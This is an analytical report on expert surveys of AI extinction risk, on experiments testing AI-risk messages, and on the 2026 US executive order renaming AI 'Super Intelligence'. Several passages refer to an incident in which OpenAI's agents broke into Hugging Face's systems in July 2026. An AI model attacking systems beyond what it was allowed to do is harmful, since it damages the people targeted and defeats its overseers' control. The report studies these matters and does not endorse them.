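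That makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. Some researchers don't take part because they object to such surveys altogether. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* mentions one, a former president of a leading AI society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the surveys may attract researchers optimistic about what AI can achieve. Portfolio adds that people at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

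Self-selected audiences can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who attended a Harvard event about AI risk. Before it began, their median answer to a similar question was in the 40 to 60 per cent range, roughly ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The question's wording and date also differed, but much of the gap surely comes from who chose to attend.

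Small probabilities would be hard to measure even with a perfect sample. Grace describes another study in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. She replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means a tiny number would be more likely to write 0 or 1 per cent than 5. Her reply is reasonable, but it would be unwise to treat 10 per cent as a precise measurement.

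### Other expert surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel about AI. In April and May 2026, its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, and the median among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, was 2047. The institute counted a system as AGI only if it outperformed nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

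This is much slower than the companies' leaders expect. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the panel's earlier forecasts with Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. But according to Portfolio, ordinary people predicted even less progress than the experts on 71 per cent of the panel's questions.

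Surveys also define catastrophe differently. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, reports that in the spring the institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of the world's population. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a far lower threshold in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which 272 experts judged each of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 5 per cent likely to have catastrophic results. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. A very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone, so these figures are not estimates of the risk of extinction.

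The website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Thirty-nine per cent wanted to slow development of the most advanced AI, and another 16 per cent wanted to pause it. About six of the 103 said superintelligence already exists. The survey is newer than AI Impacts' but far too small to show that opinion has changed, since the margin of error would be about nine points even if the respondents were a random sample.

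### What experts agree on

Companies openly say they are trying to build AGI, so no survey is needed to support that claim. Many experts agree that the risks deserve attention. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety, which is consistent with Field's 78 per cent. These majorities are large but well below 97 per cent.

Experts can agree that a risk deserves attention without considering it the most urgent one. Portfolio mentions a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. In AI Impacts' survey, 83 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Researchers can also take the danger seriously and still expect good results. In the 2023 round, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more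 likely than bad ones.

Experts disagree about when superintelligence might arrive, how likely a catastrophe is and how fast AI development should go. When AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. It would therefore be false to summarise that survey as "experts want AI to slow down" or "experts want AI to speed up".

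### Statements and signatures

Readers can easily mistake joint statements for surveys. The 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, for example, was a single sentence that called reducing that risk a global priority. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* lists Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award in computing, among the signatories.

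A list of signatories doesn't show how many people refused to sign, never heard about the statement or disliked its wording. Even if all of the several hundred signatories had been among the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts contacts, they would have made up only a few per cent of that group, though this doesn't show that the others disagreed. The statement also gives no probability of extinction, so someone who puts it at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 90 per cent could both sign.

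In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and scientists from AI laboratories published a paper together. Co-authors have to accept pages of argument and qualifications, so a paper like this is better evidence of what they think than a signature on a one-sentence statement. But because co-authors choose one another, it is no better evidence of what other researchers think.

One eminent scientist's signature on a statement about extinction risk is enough to disprove the claim that no serious scientist worries about it. Showing that most scientists worry requires a survey of a representative sample.

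Journalists can also turn one expert's guess into a group's finding. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Jacob Coxon's warning, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and says "this decade", which would cut the period from ten years to about four. The article itself reports his words correctly. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance within a decade was not unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to estimate it. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that scientific claims have to be open to disproof.

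### Consensus messages about AI

No published experiment seems to have tested how telling people how much experts agree about AI's risks affects what they believe. The closest study, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), is about AI's benefits. In two experiments, consensus messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement, and higher estimates were linked to more favourable beliefs, more hope and more support for AI research. As with climate change, the effect on support was indirect, so the same doubts apply. The study suggests that people use expert opinion when they think about AI, but it can't show how they would react to hearing that experts are divided.

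An honest message based on AI Impacts' survey might read:

In late 2024, about 1,500 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median estimate was 10 per cent, but answers varied widely, and about a quarter of the researchers said 25 per cent or more. Only one in ten of the researchers invited took part. Nobody has a proven way to calculate this risk, so the estimates are informed guesses.

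The message gives the date because opinions may have changed since then. It includes loss of power because the question did, and Grace admits that many researchers may have had something other than literal extinction in mind. The result would sound more frightening than it is if the message left out loss of power. The message also mentions the quarter who said 25 per cent or more, so that the result doesn't sound too reassuring.

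A version for a headline or a short interview could be:

AI researchers disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. In one survey, half put the chance below 10 per cent and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more.

Climate messages nearly always aim to push beliefs in one direction, but this one could push different people in opposite directions. Someone who thought every expert dismissed the danger might become more worried, while someone in the Harvard audience who expected an even chance of catastrophe might become less worried. An experiment would have to record what each person believed beforehand, because large changes in opposite directions could average out to zero. It should also check whether people remember the spread a week later or only the 10 per cent.

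## What experiments on risk messages have found

Researchers and campaigners have tested many messages about the dangers of AI by showing people news articles, videos, slogans and a public lecture, then asking what they thought. The results appear to conflict, mostly because the studies measured different things. Some found that warnings about extinction make people more worried, and others found that extinction is the worst subject a campaigner could choose.

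### How a message experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether an article about superintelligence worries people. They recruit 1,000 people and randomly assign each one to one of two groups. One group reads the article, and the other, the control group, reads something equally long about an unrelated subject. Then everyone answers the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be similar in age, politics and temperament, so the article is the likely cause of any large difference between their answers. A few weeks later, the researchers ask everyone the questions again to see whether any effect lasted.

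Some researchers save money by giving the control group nothing to read, but any difference between the groups could then come from spending three minutes thinking about AI rather than from what the article said. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used more careful controls in *The As-If Machine*, which tested a program that helps people write a story about how a distant problem, such as a cyberattack on satellites, would affect their own lives. One control group read an expert's story about the same kind of problem, and another used the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. This let the researchers check that the program worked better than an ordinary story, and that people weren't just responding to the experience of writing with it.

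Many studies of AI messages have no control group. They ask the same people the same question before and after a message, which is weaker evidence because people can change their answers for reasons other than the message's content. Someone who has just watched a video about AI killing everyone can easily guess what answer the researchers hope for and give it. People may also think harder about a question the second time. A control group would also answer the question twice, so researchers could subtract the change caused by repetition.

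It also matters what the researchers ask. There are at least five outcomes they could measure:

- **Concern:** how worried people are, or how likely they think a catastrophe is.
- **Knowledge:** whether they accept true claims and reject false ones.
- **Policy support:** whether they favour a law, a pause or a ban.
- **Intention to act:** whether they say they will do something, such as sign a petition.
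- **Action:** whether they do it.

A message can affect one of these without affecting the others. Ashkinaze and colleagues ran their experiment once about cuts to science funding and once about satellites, with about 1,900 people in total. Compared with the expert's story, the program made both problems feel closer to people's own lives by almost the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). But it raised policy support by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding. If the researchers had measured only how close the problems felt, they would have thought the program worked about equally well for both.

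None of the studies of AI messages below recorded what anybody did afterwards.

### Articles, videos and a lecture

In December 2022 Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public more aware of threats to humanity's survival. Each survey tested one news article or video about the danger of AI on 50 American or Dutch participants. On average, participants put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century at 13.5 per cent beforehand and 20.3 per cent afterwards. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

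Georgiadis also asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction. On average, 40 per cent mentioned AI for the first time or moved it higher on their list after the article or video. This is a weak test because they had just read or heard about that risk. She also counted every upward move as a success and every downward move as no effect, so random changes in people's answers could only raise the figure. The rise from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent doesn't have this second problem, because it is an average and random rises and falls would cancel out.

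The group repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven articles and videos. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-Risk in the News* reports that people's concern rose after each one, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. An article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the estimated chance of extinction the most, by 11 percentage points. Both studies recruited people through Prolific. A commenter on the first study warned that Prolific's American users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74 per cent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Neither study measured whether the effects lasted.

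Wilson used an even weaker method in his pilot study. He recruited 80 people through Prolific and added 20 friends and relatives. He gave each person one of four texts about AI risk, then asked how much it had changed their mind. Seventy-nine per cent said they had become more concerned. But people aren't good at judging how much a text has influenced them, and his friends may have wanted to please him. He concluded that short texts have a moderate effect on concern, and cited an effect size of 0.228. That number measures how much responses differed between the four texts, so it doesn't measure the effect of reading any of them. Those differences were also small enough to be due to chance.

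The Harvard event mentioned earlier, held in March 2026, began with a talk by Nate Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised objections in a conversation with Soares, and the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin also wrote up the results. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median estimate among those 89 of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. However, they chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by only one range. The mean rose by about six points, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer.

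People who knew less beforehand changed their minds more.

| How much people had heard about the risk | Number of people | Gave a higher estimate afterwards | Gave a lower estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The result for experts comes from only two people, so it could easily be chance. The rest of the pattern is more convincing, and it makes sense, because someone who has already heard an argument has less reason to change her mind when she hears it again. Newcomers might also be more open to social pressure in a room full of worried people. Without a control group, such as people who attended a talk on another subject, we can't tell how much of the change came from that pressure.

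### Fear and hope

Campaigners disagree about whether to frighten people. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, tested this in a randomised experiment on 1,200 Americans. One group was the control, and the other three each read a different article about how very powerful AI could cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or people lost control of it. The fear article covered only the risks. The hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them. The mixed article began with fear and ended with hope.

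The fear article raised people's perception of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Nine per cent of those who read the fear article gave the risk the highest score, 7, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The fear article also led to the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in developing some AI systems. The fear and hope articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks.

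The results for regulation were different. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among people who read the hope article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. According to an automatic summary posted beneath the study, however, hope creates more support for regulation. The hope article may have had an advantage because people found it more credible and were more convinced that regulation would work. This is plausible because a frightened person who thinks nothing can be done has little reason to support a new agency.

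Johanna acknowledged faults in the study, including testing too many things without clear hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could have caused the results, as a reader from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out. Researchers could fix this by writing five frightening articles and five hopeful ones and checking whether the articles in each set have similar effects.

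A larger experiment in May 2024 tested how reading about AI's risks or benefits affects people's views. More than 3,000 Americans read either a mock news article about the risks, one about the benefits, or only a short definition of AI. The article about risks lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for jobs, health care, education and other areas by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, and the article about benefits raised them by 0.40. Reading about risks also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while reading about benefits didn't reduce it. The articles dealt with everyday subjects such as schools and hospitals, so the experiment didn't test how people react to warnings about superintelligence.

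The length of a message probably matters too. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an earlier American experiment in which people read just one sentence, either about AI's promise or about its dangers, including the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59 per cent among those who read the hopeful sentence, 55 per cent among those who read the frightening one and 58 per cent among those who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

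Similar effects occur outside the United States. In an experiment with 862 people in Germany, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) found that an article stressing progress increased trust in AI.

### Which message would make people act

The best-known evidence against talking about extinction is in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The survey tested which of 18 short messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

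The experiment used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times on average. Because MaxDiff forces people to choose, they can't rate every message "very compelling".

Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 were slightly more receptive to it, ranking it fourth out of six.

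MaxDiff can only rank messages against one another. The 18 messages would have been ranked from first to last whether all of them or none of them made people more likely to act, and there was no control group to show which was closer to the truth. People may also be wrong about what would make them act. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in their focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. So the theme that ranked first in the survey might not lead to many petitions.

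The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on public policy, but they had no obvious stake in this result, since they accept that extinction is a real danger. They suggest three reasons why messages about existential risk did poorly: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. The explanation about death is the least convincing, because the researchers themselves say that the public reacted very strongly to news of teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. A lack of personal connection fits better, because any parent can imagine losing a child, but hardly anyone can picture being killed by a superintelligent machine.

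### Scientists, journalists and company heads

If people judge a claim by its source, the same warning could have different effects depending on who gives it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested this with 2,142 Americans. Four groups each read a short text from either a scientist or a news outlet, saying that AI either helps or harms the environment. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (bad) to 100 (good). The control group's average was 8.5.

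| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | Rating rose by 20.4 points | Rating rose by 20.7 points |
| AI harms the environment | Rating fell by 28.4 points | Rating fell by 30.4 points |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the content of the message had a large effect and the messenger had almost none. Of the many outcomes they measured, the messenger clearly affected only whether people wanted a fridge with AI in it.

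The messenger may still matter in other cases. The journalists in the experiment were reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority. The scientist was also a stranger with no apparent stake, unlike the head of an AI company. Most people have no strong feelings about AI's electricity use, so participants had little reason to distrust whoever told them about it.

The Existential Risk Observatory thought that trust in the news outlet explained some of its results. More than 80 per cent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC or Time, compared with about 58 per cent for Fox News, and Fox's items did least to put AI on people's lists of extinction threats. Other results fit that explanation less well. The Fox News video raised the estimated chance of extinction by about 8 points, roughly as much as The Economist's article. One Time article raised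 the estimate by 11 points and another by only about 4. Trust in Time can't explain that difference, so unless it was due to chance, the articles themselves must have mattered a good deal.

More recent evidence comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes focus groups where Americans turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened to a script about AI risk. In late July 2026, the script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. This convinced many liberals but not conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. People in the new sessions found catastrophic risks much more plausible, and many were horrified. Most hadn't heard of the attack before.

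Incidents may persuade people better than executives do, but Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script, for example by openly admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and the news was different by then. Showing the two scripts to randomly assigned groups on the same day would be a proper test and would cost little.

### Whether extinction messages work

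These are the main results for messages about extinction or catastrophe:

| Study | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | The same people beforehand | Estimated chance of extinction | Rose from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Johanna | A control group | Perceived risk, support for policies, intentions | Most rose; fear raised perceived risk most |
| Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025 | Messages on other themes | Which messages would make people act | Came last of six themes |
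| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026 | The same people beforehand | Estimated chance of extinction or disempowerment | Mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| Engagious, 2026 | An earlier script | Reactions to the script | More persuasive with a real incident |

The findings conflict mostly because the studies measured different outcomes. The studies that measured concern found that extinction messages raise it. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which subjects would move people to act, and found that extinction would do so less than subjects closer to their own lives. Someone can read an article, decide that extinction is more likely than she thought, and still be more willing to phone her representative about her son's job.

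Format probably explains some of the rest. The messages in the MaxDiff survey were very short, while people in the other studies read whole articles, watched videos or spent an hour at a lecture. People already understand why losing a job is bad, but the claim that a machine could wipe out humanity sounds absurd to many people until they hear the argument for it, so a short format puts that claim at a disadvantage. The Existential Risk Observatory found that longer articles tended to have more effect, although there were exceptions and it tested too few articles to be sure.

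The audiences also differed. The people at Harvard had chosen to attend, so a campaigner can't predict from their reactions what would happen if she made the same argument on television.

A separate worry is that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI already does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi that found no such effect.

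The best message depends on the communicator's aim. In its first round, Engagious found that people supported six proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, and Johanna's hope article increased support for regulation at least as much as the fear article did. Someone who only wants stricter rules may therefore not need to convince anyone that extinction is likely. But talking about jobs is no substitute for explaining superintelligence, because a reader may finish a good article about unemployment still thinking that superintelligence is a kind of chatbot.

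### Whether the older findings still apply

All these studies took place before the warnings of September 2026, and the public's initial awareness of the risk has changed. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked American and Dutch participants in December 2022 to name three possible causes of human extinction, 6.9 per cent mentioned AI. Among the Americans it surveyed in April 2023, 12.3 per cent did. (The group called this growth of 178 per cent, but it is an increase of 78 per cent.) In a later survey, published as *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, about a quarter did. These figures give only a rough idea of the trend, because Prolific's users aren't representative of the public and the first round included Dutch people.

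As more people hear the argument, each new article about it probably has less effect. The Harvard survey offers some evidence for this, and Ashkinaze and colleagues provide better evidence from a randomised experiment on another subject. Their program raised policy support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story among people who knew little about science funding, but it had almost no effect among those who knew more. If AI risk works the same way, an article published now would have a smaller effect than the gains of 2022 and 2023 suggest.

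On the other hand, extinction messages may now work better than they used to because they no longer sound like science fiction. Engagious found that a real incident made the danger believable to people who had dismissed it as speculation, and by the autumn many more people had heard of such incidents. Trippenbach and colleagues based their case partly on how few people searched for "AI extinction". That argument is out of date because searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose in September, though their ranking of messages could still be correct.

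My guess is that general findings, such as the gap between worrying about something and acting on it, are safer to rely on than particular numbers or rankings. Someone could settle the question about the ranking by showing the same 18 messages to a new sample. The original survey took two days.

### Persuasion and knowledge

Most of these studies measured whether a message moved people's beliefs in the intended direction, not whether those beliefs became more accurate. When someone raises her estimate of the chance of extinction from 13 to 20 per cent, nobody can say whether she has become better informed, because nobody knows the right answer.

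Brodeur and colleagues tested messages about AI and the environment that reflected real claims on each side. Groups that read only one side or only the other ended up about 50 points apart in their ratings, on a 200-point scale. If AI's overall effect on the environment is either good or bad, at least one group must have moved away from the truth, yet by the usual standard both messages succeeded. Every group that read a message also rated itself as less well informed than the control group rated itself. The researchers suggest that people hadn't thought about how AI's energy use and its energy savings fit together. Realising how little one knows could be a kind of learning, but most campaigners aren't trying to achieve it.

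Confidence can also rise without knowledge. At the Harvard event, people with little previous exposure became much more confident in their estimates (by 0.8 points on a five-point scale) after about an hour. They may also have learned a lot, but the survey didn't measure this because it had no questions with correct answers.

A message can persuade people partly by giving them a doubtful belief. One of Wilson's four texts included the claim that, according to surveys, people who know more about AI are generally more concerned about its catastrophic risks. The evidence for this claim is mixed at best. AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers showed no such difference, and among people at the Harvard talk, familiarity with the subject had no clear relation to their estimates beforehand. A reader who accepted the claim and became more worried would still have counted as a success for the text.

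A few studies have measured something closer to knowledge. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people rated nine statements about AI, read a one-sentence definition of it, and rated the statements again. Their understanding improved by the institute's scoring, but the survey had no comparison group that skipped the definition, and people answered immediately after reading it. One of the nine statements was that AI can develop a consciousness, and the definitions the institute considered most effective made people less inclined to think of AI as conscious. Whether AI could ever be conscious is an open question, so the scoring may have partly measured agreement with the institute rather than understanding.

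Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked factual questions about AI and automation in a much larger survey experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They studied AI's effect on the economy and politics, not superintelligence, but their work shows that researchers can include factual questions in a large international study.

*Just the Facts* (2026) reports a follow-up to the experiments in which people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI. When the researchers told the AI only to provide relevant facts and counterarguments, without trying to persuade anyone, belief in the theories still fell by about 12 points out of 100, about as much as when it was trying to persuade. It did much worse when it had to persuade people without using evidence. The evidence about the conspiracy theories all supported one side, which isn't true of open questions about superintelligence.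 But the result suggests that people who want to correct plainly false beliefs can stick to the facts and still be nearly as persuasive.

### An experiment that would test knowledge

A better experiment would check whether a message makes people more accurate, not just more worried. The researchers would need factual statements that are clearly true or clearly false, and some of each kind should sound alarming and some reassuring. For example:

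| | Alarming | Reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026. | Nobody has built superintelligence. |
| **False** | Most AI researchers think AI will probably wipe out humanity. | No company is trying to build superintelligence. |

If an article only frightens a reader, she will tend to accept both alarming statements and reject both reassuring ones. She will then get two of the four right, as she would on average by guessing. If the article makes her complacent, she will also get two right. She will do better only if she has learned to tell true statements from false ones. In practice the researchers would need many more than four statements to calculate discernment (d′) separately from people's general readiness to believe.

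The researchers shouldn't mark anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction as right or wrong, but they could ask people what experts say about it. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 51 per cent of AI researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more. Suppose one participant guesses that this share is 90 per cent before reading an article, another guesses 40, and afterwards both guess 70. The first participant has learned something, since his error has fallen from 39 points to 19, but the article has misled the second, whose error has grown from 11 points to 19. The average guess rises from 65 to 70, which doesn't show whether either participant became more accurate.

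The experiment could run like this:

1. A week before the main survey, ask everyone the factual questions, so that the questions don't give away the purpose of the article they are about to read.
2. Randomly assign people to read an alarming article, a reassuring one, a balanced one, or one about something unrelated.
3. Ask about facts, concern and policy support, and include some indirect questions, as in the warehouse-fire experiments.
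4. Give people a small bonus and let them keep it or donate it to a charity concerned with AI, as a simple measure of action.
5. Ask again after a month, with some new statements as well as the old ones.

Testing people on new statements would show whether they had become better at judging claims or had only memorised some answers. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI made people less likely to believe misinformation but didn't give them a lasting ability to spot it themselves.

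This would take a lot of people. Researchers need roughly 15.7/*d*² people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between them. The climate consensus message in the 27-country study changed people's belief in climate change by at most 0.10 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.10 would take about 1,570 people per group, or about 6,300 for all four groups. If a third of them didn't return a month later, researchers would have to recruit about 9,400 at the start. That is more than a hundred times as many people as answered both surveys at Harvard, but fewer than Battiston and colleagues recruited.

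## How the names given to AI affect understanding

Until September 2026, a survey could have used "Nobody has built superintelligence" as a clear true-or-false statement. Then the American government began calling all AI "Super Intelligence", and the answer depended on which meaning the respondent had in mind.

### How a name can mislead

A name puts something in a category, and people tend to assume it has the category's other properties. The word "intelligence" groups a computer program with human minds, so people may expect the program to have feelings or want power. Critics object to the associations of "hallucination", the usual word for a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact, because it suggests that the program perceives things.

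One name can also cover things that have little in common. "AI" covers spam filters, chatbots and armed drones, so a true statement about drones can sound like a statement about all three. More specific terms have problems of their own:

| Term | How pollsters, companies or campaigners have used it | How people could misread it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | OpenAI: systems "generally smarter than humans". Forecasting Research Institute: a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | The initials tell a newcomer nothing, and the definitions set different standards |
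| Expert-level AI | Future of Life Institute: the stage before superhuman AI | A system that matches experts in one field, such as reading X-rays |
| Superhuman AI | Future of Life Institute: systems far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | A system that is better than people at one thing, such as chess |
| Superintelligence | The October 2025 statement: something nobody should develop for now | Any AI, which is what the word now means in federal documents |

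Comparing polls that use different terms can't show whether the terms matter if the polls also differ in other ways. The AI Policy Institute found 63 per cent in favour of preventing superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute found 64 per cent against developing superhuman AI, at least until it is proven safe. These figures are almost the same, but the terms could still have quite different effects because so much else differed between the surveys.

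A proper test would give everyone the same description and change only the name. The psychologist Markus Langer and his colleagues did something like this in 2022, in two experiments with 397 and 622 people. They called decision-making software an "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" or a "computer program", among other names. The name affected how complex people thought the software was and how much they trusted it. The experiments weren't about superintelligence, but they give reason to doubt that people will ignore a name.

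### The American government's new name

On 19 September 2026 President Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to vote on a better name for AI. NDTV Profit's *‘Very Ineloquent’* reports that he offered "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence, and that almost 30,000 people voted within about an hour. Hindustan Times' *‘Superior’ or ‘Extreme Intelligence’?* reports that he dropped "Supreme" from a second poll the next day, saying it was losing badly because of its connection with the Supreme Court. Neither poll included the name he eventually chose.

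On 22 September, Trump announced at the United Nations that all United States documents would from then on use "super" instead of "artificial" in the name for AI, and said he hoped the rest of the world's would too. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, quotes him as saying that the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake and it is not fake".

A week later he signed The White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that aren't laws. According to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting". Agencies don't have to rewrite old documents.

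The order's main argument is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when scientists coined "artificial intelligence" seventy years ago. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, adds that the old name implies that the technology merely imitates or automates human intelligence. The renaming probably had a political reason as well. eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026) reports that Jean-Pierre Dube, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, said the White House was worried that the backlash against AI and data centres could hold back economic growth and let China take the lead.

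Trump is partly right about "artificial". The word can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, or real but made by people, as in artificial light, and the name "artificial intelligence" doesn't make clear which sense applies. Using "super" instead doesn't resolve this, because it describes how much intelligence there is rather than how it came about.

The order's definition of the new term also doesn't fit its argument. It praises "frontier systems", meaning the most advanced ones, but defines "Super Intelligence" as American law already defines AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by humans, so a spam filter counts as super intelligence. On the same day as the order, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord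 on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are about frontier models.

The definition may change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new one for Congress to consider. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, notes that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public. For now, the firm says, the order places no obligations on private companies and has no penalties. Trump went further than his order on 8 October, when he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY".

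### The objection that the word was already taken

Walker pointed out on the day of the speech that superintelligence already meant intelligence beyond human ability, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant that. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* warned that the term could cause confusion because today's best models are nowhere near what experts mean by it. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* reports that Simon Coghlan, a digital ethics lecturer at the University of Melbourne, said the new name exaggerates what AI can do now. It also quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calling such names "just marketing". In *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, Litt (2026) objected that people already emphasize the intelligence too much and the artifice too little.

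We can usually tell from context which meaning of a word like "bank" is intended, but context doesn't help much here because both meanings come up in the same conversations about the same companies. The difference in spelling helps only careful readers, and listeners can't hear it.

For example, take the sentence "The risk from super intelligence is no longer hypothetical, because super intelligence attacked a company in July."

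- In the order's sense, this is true. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and they are AI systems under the legal definition.
- In the usual sense, it is false, because no superintelligent system existed in July.

When current AI is called "superintelligence", or "SI", people who hear that SI is attacking companies may think that machines far beyond human ability are already doing so. The name can also make people complacent, because someone who used "SI" to write an email this morning may decide that warnings about superintelligence are silly.

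The same problem arises in policy. Tom's Hardware reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would set penalties on a par with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A voter who knows only the government's definition could think Sanders wants to punish people for running a spam filter.

### Who uses the new name, and whether it changed beliefs

Some agencies changed their language quickly. Arnold & Porter mention that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards, posted a notice that it was updating its communications. The government site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* also applies the name to earlier policies, describing 2025 orders as "on Super Intelligence" and offering schoolchildren "SI literacy". A visitor could easily think the government had been teaching children about machines smarter than humans.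 But a copy of the White House's web page for the order still has a menu link called "Lead the World in AI".

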